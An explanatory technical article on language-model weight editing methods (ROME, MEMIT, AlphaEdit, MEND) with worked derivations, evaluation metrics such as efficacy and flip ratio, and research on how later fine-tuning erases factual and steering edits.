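# Do edits to a language model's weights last? Later fine-tuning, repeated editing, and what factual edits predict for edits of goals

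## How a fact is written into a model's weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Its knowledge of the world is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. A weight edit directly changes some of those numbers after training, and is meant to change one piece of knowledge or behaviour and leave the rest alone. Most of the edits that researchers have studied replace one stored fact with another. The usual motive is to avoid the cost of retraining a large model to correct a few answers that are outdated or mistaken. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom. A good edit would correct the model's answer to that question and to rewordings of it, without changing its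 answers to unrelated questions, such as those about football.

Making such an edit is now fairly easy, but it is harder to know whether it will last. After correcting a model, developers usually train it further for new tasks and add more corrections, sometimes thousands. Changing a fact also has consequences for other facts, which the edit may or may not update. If the same techniques work on a model's dispositions or goals, it matters a good deal whether the change is still there after the next round of training. Both how long an edit lasts and how far its effects spread depend on how it changes the weights, which is usually by adding a small correction to one or a few large matrices.

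### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers known as the hidden state. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. Attention adds information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) adds something that it computes from that token's vector alone:

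m = W_out σ(W_in x)

Here x is the hidden state after a rescaling step. The matrix W_in turns it into a longer vector, usually four times as long, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The function σ then acts on each number in that vector separately, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. Finally, W_out brings the result back to the original length.

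MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that each layer works like a lookup table with soft matching. Each row of W_in is a key, a pattern to compare with the input, and each key has a corresponding value in W_out. The layer's output is the sum of the values, weighted by how well each key matches. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the idea back to the transformer's inventors, but Geva and colleagues tested it on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer matched texts that end in "substitutes", and one in the last layer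 matched texts about television shows. In the upper layers, the word that a value most strongly promoted was the real next word in the text that activated its key most strongly up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

The same experiments showed that a fact is unlikely to be stored in a single key-value pair. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked next word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual value in the sum.

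Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore used a coarser reading, which the main editing methods build on. They call the whole middle vector, σ(W_in x), the key k, and the layer's whole output the value v. Since v = W_out k, the second matrix, W_out, is then the entire memory. Multiplying it by the key for a subject, such as the Space Needle, gives a vector that encodes what the layer contributes about that subject. From here on, W means W_out.

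A matrix can serve as a memory in this way only approximately. If middle vectors have 4,096 numbers, at most 4,096 keys can be mutually perpendicular. A model deals with far more subjects than that, so its keys overlap, and changing what W returns for one key will generally change what it returns for others.

### Deriving ROME's update

Meng and his co-authors turned this interpretation into an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact into one MLP layer. ROME represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). In this example, the edit changes the object from Seattle to Paris.

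"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" chose a layer for ROME to edit by running GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. The experiment added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model tended to lose the right answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to measure how much of the answer's probability came back. Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect, and MLP layers accounted for much more of it than attention did. ROME makes its edit at the place this procedure picks out, though whether the fact is stored there is a separate question.

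ROME next computes a key, k, for the subject. The middle vector at the last token of the subject's name varies with the text before it, so Meng and colleagues average that vector over 50 random snippets of text, each placed before the name.

The new value v* takes more work to find, because nobody knows in advance which vector represents "located in Paris". ROME freezes all the weights, substitutes a trial vector for the layer's output at the subject's last token, and improves that vector by gradient descent (small repeated steps that reduce an error) until the model completes "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris". The error also includes a penalty for any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", because v* replaces the layer's entire output for the Space Needle, and a vector tuned only to produce "Paris" might lose the information that the Space Needle is a tower.

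What remains is to change W so that it returns v* for k and disturbs other keys as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys that the layer already handles, and V the matrix of values that belong to them. ROME assumes that training has left W as the best least-squares fit, the matrix that minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

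W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error, but under the condition that Ŵk = v* exactly. Because W was already the best fit, this comes to the same thing as minimising ‖ΔW K‖², where ΔW = Ŵ − W. In words, ROME looks for the change that alters the layer's outputs for the old keys least, in total squared distance. The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector Λ that enforces the condition. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

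Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for K Kᵀ. Most terms cancel:

ΔW C = Λ kᵀ, so ΔW = Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition fixes Λ. Since (W + ΔW)k must equal v*, the product Λ(kᵀC⁻¹k) must equal v* − Wk, and so

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is a column times a row, a matrix of rank one, which explains the method's name. The column, v* − Wk, is the gap between the value ROME wants the layer to return and the value it returns now. The row decides which inputs receive that correction, and how much of it. For any other key q, the output changes by the same gap multiplied by

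(kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This fraction is 1 when q is the edited key k and 0 when q has no overlap with k, measured using C. When the overlap is partial, only part of the edit applies to q.

C records which directions the layer's keys usually point in. Nobody has the full list of keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the middle vectors the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying C by any nonzero number leaves ROME's ΔW unchanged, so only the relative sizes of C's entries matter. Dividing by C shifts the edit away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily and towards those it rarely uses.

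### The update in two dimensions

Take a layer whose keys and values have only two numbers each, and let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The edit should make the key k = (1, 0) return v* = (0, 1). It now returns (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). Because C is the identity, the row is just k, and ΔW has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The new W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

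After the edit, (1, 0) returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1), which is perpendicular to k, still returns itself. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which also used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). Because its overlap with k is 0.6, it receives 0.6 of the correction. If (1, 0) stood for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for some other tower in Seattle, the edit would also have shifted the second tower's stored location part of the way to Paris.

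A different C shows what the covariance does. Suppose that text about the second tower is common, so that the layer's old keys consist of nine copies of (0.6, 0.8) and one copy each of (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the same formula, the edited key still returns exactly (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) now returns about (0.51, 0.89), close to its old value. But (0, 1), which the edit left unchanged under the previous C, now returns about (0.64, 0.36). ROME has moved the interference from a common key to a rare one, which is sensible provided that the sample used to compute C resembles the text the model will later process.

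### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time. Side effects accumulate over repeated edits, which can eventually break the model, as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) documents. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which is designed to write a large batch of facts in a single update.

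MEMIT gives up ROME's exact condition. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as balancing preservation of old associations against memorisation of new ones, and the difference is that ROME insists on the new one while MEMIT only counts it among the errors to be minimised. Stack the new keys as columns of a matrix K₁, and stack the gaps between wanted and present values as columns of R. The least-squares solution is

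ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sample text multiplied by a constant λ. The constant sets how much the old keys weigh against the new ones, and a typical value is 15,000. Unlike in ROME, the scale matters here. For a single fact, the formula works out to ROME's update multiplied by a/(1 + a), where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the first toy example, with C₀ the identity, a is 1 and MEMIT goes exactly half way: the key (1, 0) returns (0.5, 0.5). Raising λ protects old knowledge and weakens new edits, and Meng and his co-authors found just this trade when they varied it.

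MEMIT's other change is to spread the edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first searches for a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer, much as ROME searches for v*. It then works upward from layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the required change. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT remeasures what is missing before it edits each new layer, because a change in one layer alters the keys that reach the next. Each layer's share is small, which helps keep any single matrix close to its original.

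Meng and colleagues report that when they used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model ranked the new answer above the old one in 98.9% of cases. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it did so in only 50.2% of cases, about what chance would give. For small batches, however, ROME's edits held up better than MEMIT's under rewording, which they attribute to ROME's exact condition.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *AlphaEdit* to protect old knowledge during editing. They argue that earlier methods sacrifice some of that knowledge to make their edits succeed, and that a better method would avoid this trade-off. Suppose K₀ holds the keys of the facts to be kept, and ΔW is the change to the layer's weights W. If ΔW K₀ = 0, then (W + ΔW)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer returns exactly what it did before for every one of those keys. The authors describe such a ΔW as being in the null space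 of K₀, which means that its rows are perpendicular to all the protected keys.

To get there, they collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, form K₀K₀ᵀ, and break it down into perpendicular directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) that says how heavily the protected keys use it. They discard the directions in use and build from the others a projection matrix P, which strips out of any row the part that lies along a direction in use. Every update then has the form ΔW = ΔP, where Δ is whatever the solver finds, and the solver can concentrate on the new facts. Two extra terms keep the update small and protect the keys K_p of facts written in earlier rounds. The solution is

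ΔW = R K₁ᵀ P (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

which looks like MEMIT's formula with P inserted and the term for old keys gone. P depends only on the protected sample, so one computation of it serves for all later edits.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. In the toy example, protecting the key (0, 1) leaves the whole line through (1, 0) free for editing. If (0.6, 0.8) is protected as well, no direction is perpendicular to both keys, so P is zero and AlphaEdit cannot make any edits. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but a hundred thousand keys will tend to use nearly all of them at least slightly. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and treat any up to 0.01 as zero. AlphaEdit therefore protects a sample of facts, with a small error.

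### Editors that learn to edit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute their changes to the weights from a formula. Other methods train a second, smaller network to do the editing. One of these is MEND, the method in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. It starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary training on the corrected answer would push the weights. Applying the gradient from one example directly tends to overfit, so that the model learns the sentence but gets worse on neighbouring prompts. MEND instead passes the gradient through the trained editor network, which returns a modified update. This is practical because the gradient of a weight matrix for a single token is always a column vector times a row vector. The editor can work on those two vectors, which for a d-by-d matrix contain about 2d numbers, instead of all d² entries.

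Mitchell and colleagues train the editor on a large set of example edits and score it on whether the edited model gives the new answer to a reworded question and how little its predictions shift on an unrelated one. The editor thus learns from examples how to limit side effects, which ROME does using C. MEND scales badly. In the MEMIT experiments on GPT-J, its performance fell off quickly at six simultaneous edits, and at 10,000 it had almost no effect on the model. MEND combines the updates for many facts by adding them together. MALMEN, a later editor of the same type, improves on this by solving a least-squares problem, similar to MEMIT's, for the one change that fits them all best.

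### How researchers score an edit

Nearly every result on editing is a percentage on one of two datasets, and the same percentage can mean quite different things on each.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact alongside ROME. It has 21,919 records, and each asks for a false fact, so that the model cannot score by knowing the answer already. One record turns the American footballer Percy Snow from a linebacker into a goaltender. With the request come two rewordings, which the authors deliberately precede with irrelevant text, and ten prompts about similar subjects whose true answer is the old one, in this case other linebackers. Three measures follow:

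- Efficacy is the share of edits for which the new answer has a higher probability than the old one on the prompt used for the edit.
- Paraphrase success applies the same test to the rewordings.
- Neighbourhood success turns it round for the similar subjects: the true answer should still have a higher probability than the newly written one.

Other authors use different names for these three properties. In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) call efficacy "reliability", paraphrase success "generality", and neighbourhood success "locality" or "specificity".

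All three measures are necessary, because a method can improve one at the expense of another. On 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, each edited separately, plain training of a single layer on the new fact reached 100% efficacy and 87.9% paraphrase success. Its neighbourhood success was only 40.4%, against 78.1% for the untouched model, because the edited model had learned to say "goaltender" about football players generally. Tightly limiting how far each weight could move kept neighbourhood success at 70.3%, but paraphrase success fell to 48.7%. ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrase and 75.4% on neighbourhood.

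The other dataset, zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), is an older set of questions and answers that researchers later used to study editing. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of its records, each with a factual statement, a paraphrase and one unrelated statement. The facts are true, and models already know some of them. The unrelated statement, like CounterFact's similar subjects, is used to check whether an edit changes other facts. It is a weak test, because an edit about a linebacker is unlikely to affect a random fact about something else. On the unrelated statements, all seven methods in the ROME paper's zsRE comparison scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, and the unedited model scored 24.2%.

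zsRE, though, is the stricter test of efficacy. It counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction from its whole vocabulary. On CounterFact, the new answer only has to be more probable than one particular alternative. If an edited model gives "goaltender" a probability of 0.2% and "linebacker" 0.1%, the edit succeeds on CounterFact, although the model will almost certainly say something else. A model so badly damaged that it ranks words almost at random would still get about half of CounterFact's comparisons right, but almost nothing right on zsRE.

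Fang and colleagues tested several editors on both datasets by making 2,000 edits, in successive batches of 100, to the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3:

| Model | Efficacy on CounterFact (%) | Efficacy on zsRE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 37.0 |
| After ROME | 64.4 | 2.0 |
| After MEMIT | 65.7 | 34.6 |
| After AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.5 |

On CounterFact, ROME and MEMIT look mediocre and about equal. On zsRE, the model hardly ever produced the right answer after ROME's edits, and after MEMIT's it did slightly worse than the unedited model. Some of the difference between datasets may arise because they ask for different facts, and the gap nearly disappears on GPT-J, where ROME scored 57.5% on CounterFact and 56.4% on zsRE. Still, a CounterFact efficacy in the fifties or sixties is weak evidence that an edit has any effect. AlphaEdit's two figures are more reliable, and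 Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same ones (99.3% and 94.5%) when they reran the test with the original code.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA

Developers change their models far more often by fine-tuning than by editing. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at summarising or following instructions. Different forms of fine-tuning affect an edited matrix differently.

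Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If W already contains a ROME edit, training adjusts the sum of the earlier weights and the edit, without any record of which part is which.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. B has only a few columns, and A has the same number of rows. This number, called the rank, is often 8 or 16. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 entries, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 41,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million, which is why the method is popular. One of the two small matrices starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. An edit already in W keeps its exact numerical value throughout training, but the model's output depends on the sum W + BA, and BA may counteract the edit.

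DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) is a variant that separates the length of each column of the matrix from its direction. It trains the lengths directly and applies a LoRA-style addition to the directions:

W′ = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

where ‖·‖ takes the length of each column and m holds the trained lengths. The stored W is again fixed. But the model no longer computes with W plus something. It computes with a rescaled version, in which whole columns, and any part of an edit that lies in them, can grow or shrink.

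A ROME edit has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA, one column times one row. Even a rank-one LoRA on the same matrix could therefore cancel the edit exactly, while leaving the edited weights unchanged.

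## What it means for an edit to persist

Since a LoRA can cancel an edit without touching the weights that hold it, "does the edit last?" is too vague to answer. People who ask it may want to know any of four things:

- whether the model still gives the edited answer, or acts in the edited way (behavioural persistence)
- whether the numerical change is still there in the matrices (weight persistence)
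- whether the edited fact holds up as well under further training as facts the model learned in pretraining
- whether the edit still works when the question is reworded.

The answers can differ for the same model. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to write 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J and then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on commonsense reasoning questions. Efficacy fell from 96.63% to 66.52%. The edit remained unchanged in the weights, but the model no longer produced many of the edited facts.

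### The drop in efficacy

The simplest measure of edit decay is the relative drop in efficacy, which divides the loss by the starting value. For GPT-J it is

(96.63 − 66.52) / 96.63 = 30.11 / 96.63 ≈ 31%

Dividing the loss by the starting score matters when editors start from different levels. The same treatment took GPT2-XL from 62.61% to 20.34%, a loss of 42 percentage points. That is moderately more than GPT-J's 30, but it is 68% of GPT2-XL's starting score.

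One weakness of the formula is that it assumes an unedited model would score zero. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Llama2 preferred the false CounterFact answer in 20% of cases before any editing, in 96% after 100 AlphaEdit edits, and in 66% after fine-tuning confined to the edited layers. The relative drop is again 31%. But the edits had added only 76 percentage points, and fine-tuning removed 30 of those, or 39%.

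### Edits that stop working and edits that start

Efficacy is an average, and it can stay level while many individual edits change sides. Cheng and colleagues therefore add the edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Suppose that someone makes 1,000 edits and checks each one twice, with these invented results:

| | Succeeds after fine-tuning | Fails after fine-tuning |
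|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after editing | 640 (stable) | 160 (erased) |
| Fails after editing | 150 (emergent) | 50 (impossible) |

The flip ratio is 20%, because 160 of the 800 edits that worked at first stopped working. Efficacy falls only from 80% to 79%, because 150 edits that had failed at first began to work. Efficacy alone would therefore make the edits look almost perfectly persistent.

The names in the table are those that Cheng and colleagues give to the four outcomes, and they found real cases of each:

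- Stable: an edit changed Toko Yasuda's instrument from guitar to piano, and the model still answered "piano" after fine-tuning.
- Erased: asked where the lichen family Ramalinaceae belongs, the edited model correctly answered "Lecanorales". After fine-tuning it answered "Ramalinaceae", which merely repeats the question.
- Emergent: an edit was meant to change the native language of Symeon of Polotsk from Russian to French. The edited model went on answering "Russian", and only the fine-tuned one answered "French".
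- Impossible: the target for Priyankara Wickramasinghe's date of birth was 12 May 1977, and the model answered "1 May 1977" both before and after fine-tuning.

Emergent edits are odd because fine-tuning on commonsense questions should not teach a model that Symeon spoke French. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits written in one batch interfere with each other. An edit that raises the probability of "Russian" for one person may lower that of "French" for another, and when fine-tuning weakens the first edit, the second begins to work. They inferred this from individual examples and did not test it. If they are right, some of the gains in efficacy after fine-tuning are a by-product of losing other edits. This could explain part of the rise for GPT2-XL, from 77.85% to 81.22%, when full fine-tuning followed 1,000 MEMIT edits.

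If both measures use the same yes-or-no score, the relative drop can't exceed the flip ratio, because emergent edits can only make the drop smaller. But Cheng and colleagues report a flip ratio of only 15.6% for the GPT-J experiment with the 31% drop. The two numbers must come from different ways of scoring, so the published flip ratios are better for comparing settings than for counting lost edits.

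### What the model answers once an edit is gone

Fine-tuning that erases an edit sometimes restores the model's old answer, but it can also produce a different one. Cheng and colleagues give examples of both. One edit changed the country of the Indian television programme *Savdhaan India* to Poland, and fine-tuning changed it back to India. Another changed the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". They observe that the model often falls back on a more common word of the same kind.

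Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, followed one such case through training. They used ROME on GPT-2 XL to change the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text. These were the model's most probable next words:

| Stage | Most probable | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | Microsoft (25.8%) | Nokia (20.1%) | the (10.7%) |
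| After the edit | Apple (99.2%) | Nokia (0.4%) | Google (0.1%) |
| After 0.8 passes through the training data | Intel (18.3%) | Apple (12.6%) | IBM (5.6%) |
| After 2 passes | Intel (24.7%) | Nokia (14.7%) | Google (8%) |

Wen and Zhang had removed texts containing the prompt's main words from the training data, so the web text is unlikely to have taught the model that Intel made Windows Mobile. The pattern was similar across all 50 of their ROME edits. The edited word lost probability quickly, words of the same category gained it, and the true answer stayed improbable. High confidence in an edit, such as the 99.2% here, doesn't mean the edit will last. GPT-2 XL gave the right word a probability of only about 60% for facts it had learned in pretraining, yet those facts survived much better.

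Later work casts doubt on Wen and Zhang's conclusion that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge, which they drew because the true answer so rarely came back. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that ROME and MEMIT make the edited layer write an unusually strong signal. On their account, later layers attend to this signal so heavily that they no longer retrieve the original fact, which the model still encodes. They could reverse edits by switching off some of the edited weights, and the same selection worked for many facts. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovers the old facts through the prompt alone. Across three models and five editing methods, it recovered 80.07% of the edited facts held out for testing.

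The old answer can be missing from a model's ordinary replies and still be recoverable. Whether it appears may even depend on how the model is asked. When *The Future of Facts* (2026) updated facts by continued fine-tuning, the model could end up generating only the new answer but accepting both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify them. Such an update would look complete in a test that covers only what the model generates.

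### Edited facts beside pretrained ones

Further training makes models forget things in general, so a lost edit may be little evidence about editing itself. Wen and Zhang control for this by computing a retention rate separately for edited and pretrained facts. The rate is the share of prompts for which the model ranks the wanted word as most probable, after skipping stop words such as "the". With 50 edited facts, each counts for two percentage points.

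For comparison, Wen and Zhang picked 100 facts that the unedited model already knew. The model retained about 80% of these after editing, and the rate stayed near 80% through four kinds of fine-tuning. Retention of the edited facts started at 100%, because they kept editing until every edit succeeded, but for most combinations of editor and training task it ended lower than retention of the pretrained facts. Because the starting points differ, the change matters as well as the final level. Fine-tuning caused almost no further loss of the pretrained facts, so general forgetting does not explain the loss of the edits.

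The two groups of facts are not perfectly matched, however. The pretrained facts were all true, and Wen and Zhang had selected them because the model predicted them with high confidence, while the edited facts were all false. Other facts a model has learned about Microsoft support its link to Windows, but they don't support an edit that names Apple instead. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between true and false statements rather than between pretraining and editing. Edits that correct real mistakes might last longer than these experiments suggest.

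### Persistence through later edits, and on rewordings

When a model keeps being edited, an earlier edit can be tested after any number of later ones. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an edit's age as the number of edits made since, and retests old edits at regular intervals. Plotting accuracy against age gives a forgetting curve, whose half-life is the age at which accuracy has fallen to half its value for new edits. For example, if accuracy is 90% for new edits, 50% after 100 further edits and 40% after 200, the half-life is 150 edits, where a straight line between the last two points crosses 45%.

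The same benchmark also measures temporal consistency, the share of correct answers that are still correct at the next test. This is a round-by-round counterpart to the flip ratio. If an edit's results over four rounds are right, right, wrong, right, its consistency is 50%, because two correct answers were followed by another test and only the first was still correct in that test. The recovery in the last round does not count, because the measure only tracks what happens after a correct answer.

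Gu and colleagues also subtract accuracy on the original wording from accuracy on paraphrases. A strongly negative result means that the model can repeat the edit on the sentence used to test it but has trouble when someone asks in other words. The same subtraction is useful after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues report these scores for Llama2 with AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, before and after fine-tuning all layers:

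| | Own prompt (%) | Rewordings (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 edits, before | 100.00 | 95.75 | −4.25 |
| 1,000 edits, after | 90.55 | 77.03 | −13.52 |
| 100 edits, before | 96.00 | 87.50 | −8.50 |
| 100 edits, after | 98.00 | 93.00 | −5.00 |

With 1,000 edits, testing only the original prompts would have missed about half of the loss. With 100 edits, the gap between original and reworded prompts narrowed, so the loss is not always greater on reworded prompts.

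### How much of an edited behaviour is left

A behaviour such as brevity has no right answer to count, and it usually comes in degrees. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, changed how briefly models answer by embedded steering. This technique finds a direction in a model's internal activations that goes with a behaviour, and builds a strengthening or weakening of that direction into the weights. To see how much of the change survives further training, they define behavioural preservation as

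P = (base − fine-tuned) / (base − edited)

where each term is a measurement of the same behaviour at a different stage. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 82.2 tokens on average when asked for a brief answer. Steering cut this to 53.2. After a further round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people would be expected to prefer, the average was 54.6. This gives

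P = (82.2 − 54.6) / (82.2 − 53.2) = 27.6 / 29.0 ≈ 0.95

A P of 1 means the whole effect is still there, and a P of 0 means the model's behaviour has returned to what it was before the edit. P can go above 1, if training pushes the behaviour further in the edited direction, or below 0.

P can mislead when the edit had only a small effect. Qwen3-14B's answers were already short, at 30.8 tokens, and steering cut them to 17.1. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, they were back up to 26.8 tokens. Only 4 of the original 13.7 tokens of shortening remained, so P is 0.29, even though the answers had grown by less than 10 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, where steering removed 84.7 tokens, the same growth would have left P at 0.89. Glass and colleagues call the low value partly an artefact of the small denominator, though they also warn against dismissing it. Most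 of the effect on Qwen3-14B was lost, but P cannot be used to rank models by how much their behaviour changed.

The formula also leaves out what the training would have done to an unedited model. For Llama-3.1-8B after RLHF, P is 1.09, which suggests that the edit became slightly stronger. But the same RLHF also shortened the unsteered model's answers, from 169.8 tokens to 131.3, while the steered model's ended at 77.4. The gap between the two shrank from 84.7 tokens to 53.9, so by this comparison only 64% of the steering's effect was left. Some of the shrinkage may have occurred because answers already cut to 85 tokens are hard to shorten further. Still, a P close to 1 is not enough to show that the edit accounts for the whole measured effect.

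### How much of the weight change is left

For weight persistence, Glass and colleagues look at the part of each edited matrix W that writes along the steering direction d. This part is the row vector dᵀW. Steering makes it shorter or longer, and the vector recovery ratio is the share of that change in length which training undoes:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_fine-tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

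Suppose dᵀW starts as (10, 0) and an edit reduces it to (0, 0). If training then changes it to (1, 0), ρ = (1 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.1, and a tenth of what the edit removed has returned. Training that changes it to (0, 1) instead also gives a ρ of 0.1, but restores none of the original pattern.

Glass and colleagues therefore also calculate a reversal fraction, which counts only the part of the training update that points directly against the edit. If E is the change made by the edit and U is the change made by training, the fraction is −⟨U, E⟩/‖E‖², where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the toy case, E is (−10, 0). A training update of (1, 0) gives 10/100, or 0.1, as before, while an update of (0, 1) gives 0.

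SOLAR-10.7B was the clearest case of an edit losing its effect on behaviour while remaining in the weights. Steering had cut the model's answers from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, and supervised fine-tuning brought them back up to 128.2 (P = −0.03). Yet the edit was still almost intact in the weights, with ρ at most 0.001. Both weight measures cover only the matrices that carry the edit, so they would miss any change elsewhere in the network that cancelled its effect.

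## Why unrelated training wears an edit away

Edits disappear even when later training is unrelated to them, as with the filtered web text that Wen and Zhang used. Fine-tuning only reduces the error on its own examples, and on text like this, that error doesn't directly depend on whether the model names Apple or Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile.

A good explanation also has to explain why facts learned in pretraining mostly survive the same training. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most of the evidence for them is correlational. For factual edits, they have used direct interventions to test only which layers the later training changes and which of the edited weights an edit needs.

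### How training on one text changes the answer to another

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit made the layer return (0, 1) for the Space Needle's key, k = (1, 0). Let the first number be the score for Seattle and the second the score for Paris, so that Paris wins by 1 to 0. Later training adds an update U to the layer, which then returns

(W + ΔW + U)k = (0, 1) + Uk

The edit fails once Uk raises Seattle's score, relative to that of Paris, by more than 1.

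In plain gradient descent, a training text with key q adds the matrix g qᵀ to U, where g is a change to the layer's output that would reduce the error on that text. This changes the layer's output for the edited key k by g multiplied by the overlap qᵀk. A training text that never mentions the Space Needle can therefore change the model's answer about it if the text's key overlaps with k.

Suppose the later data are about the other tower in Seattle, whose key is (0.6, 0.8). Training moves that tower's output from (0, 1.4), where the edit had pushed it, back to (0.6, 0.8). The smallest U that does this adds (0.36, −0.36) to the output for k, so Paris still scores higher than Seattle, 0.64 to 0.36. If the overlap were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the same repair would reverse those scores. In this example, training removes part of the edit by correcting its side effects.

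An edit can fail even when U is zero, because training may change the earlier layers that produce the key. If the Space Needle's key moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8), the edited layer returns (0, −0.2) and the answer reverts to Seattle. Changes to later layers can also undo the edit, because those layers turn this layer's output into an answer.

If overlap matters, training data full of facts should damage edits more than other data does. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, the conference version of the study described above, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned edited models on HotpotQA, a question set covering 97,900 entities. In five of six comparisons, efficacy ended lower than after training on commonsense questions. For GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, it was 75.56% after HotpotQA and 89.87% after the commonsense questions.

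But overlap can't fully explain how well edits last. Factual statements in CounterFact's format should produce keys very similar to those of the edits, yet when Wen and Zhang trained models on such statements, ROME's edits lasted better than those of any other editor they tried. On web text, film reviews and instructions, ROME's and MEMIT's edits were the least durable. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME prepares a model to process statements in CounterFact's format. Whatever the reason, the direction of the changes must matter as well as the amount of overlap.

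### Larger shifts, in more layers

Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations. Using 40 prompts about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks, they measured how far editing, fine-tuning, or one followed by the other moved the activations at each layer of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2. Fine-tuning moved them much further than editing did, and in more layers. The two shifts were nearly at right angles, and the activations after both resembled those after fine-tuning alone. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an edit makes a small, local change, which the broader changes from fine-tuning can overwrite.

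However, a large shift perpendicular to an edit does not necessarily undo it. In the toy example, the edit moved the output along (−1, 1). Adding a perpendicular shift of (1, 1) takes the output from (0, 1) to (1, 2), and Paris still leads Seattle by 1. But the shift can raise a third answer above the edited one. If London's score is 0.8 times the sum of the two numbers, it starts below Paris's score, at 0.8 to 1, and ends above it, at 2.4 to 2. That would fit the Windows Mobile case, in which Intel overtook Apple while Microsoft remained improbable. The right angle itself is not very informative, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

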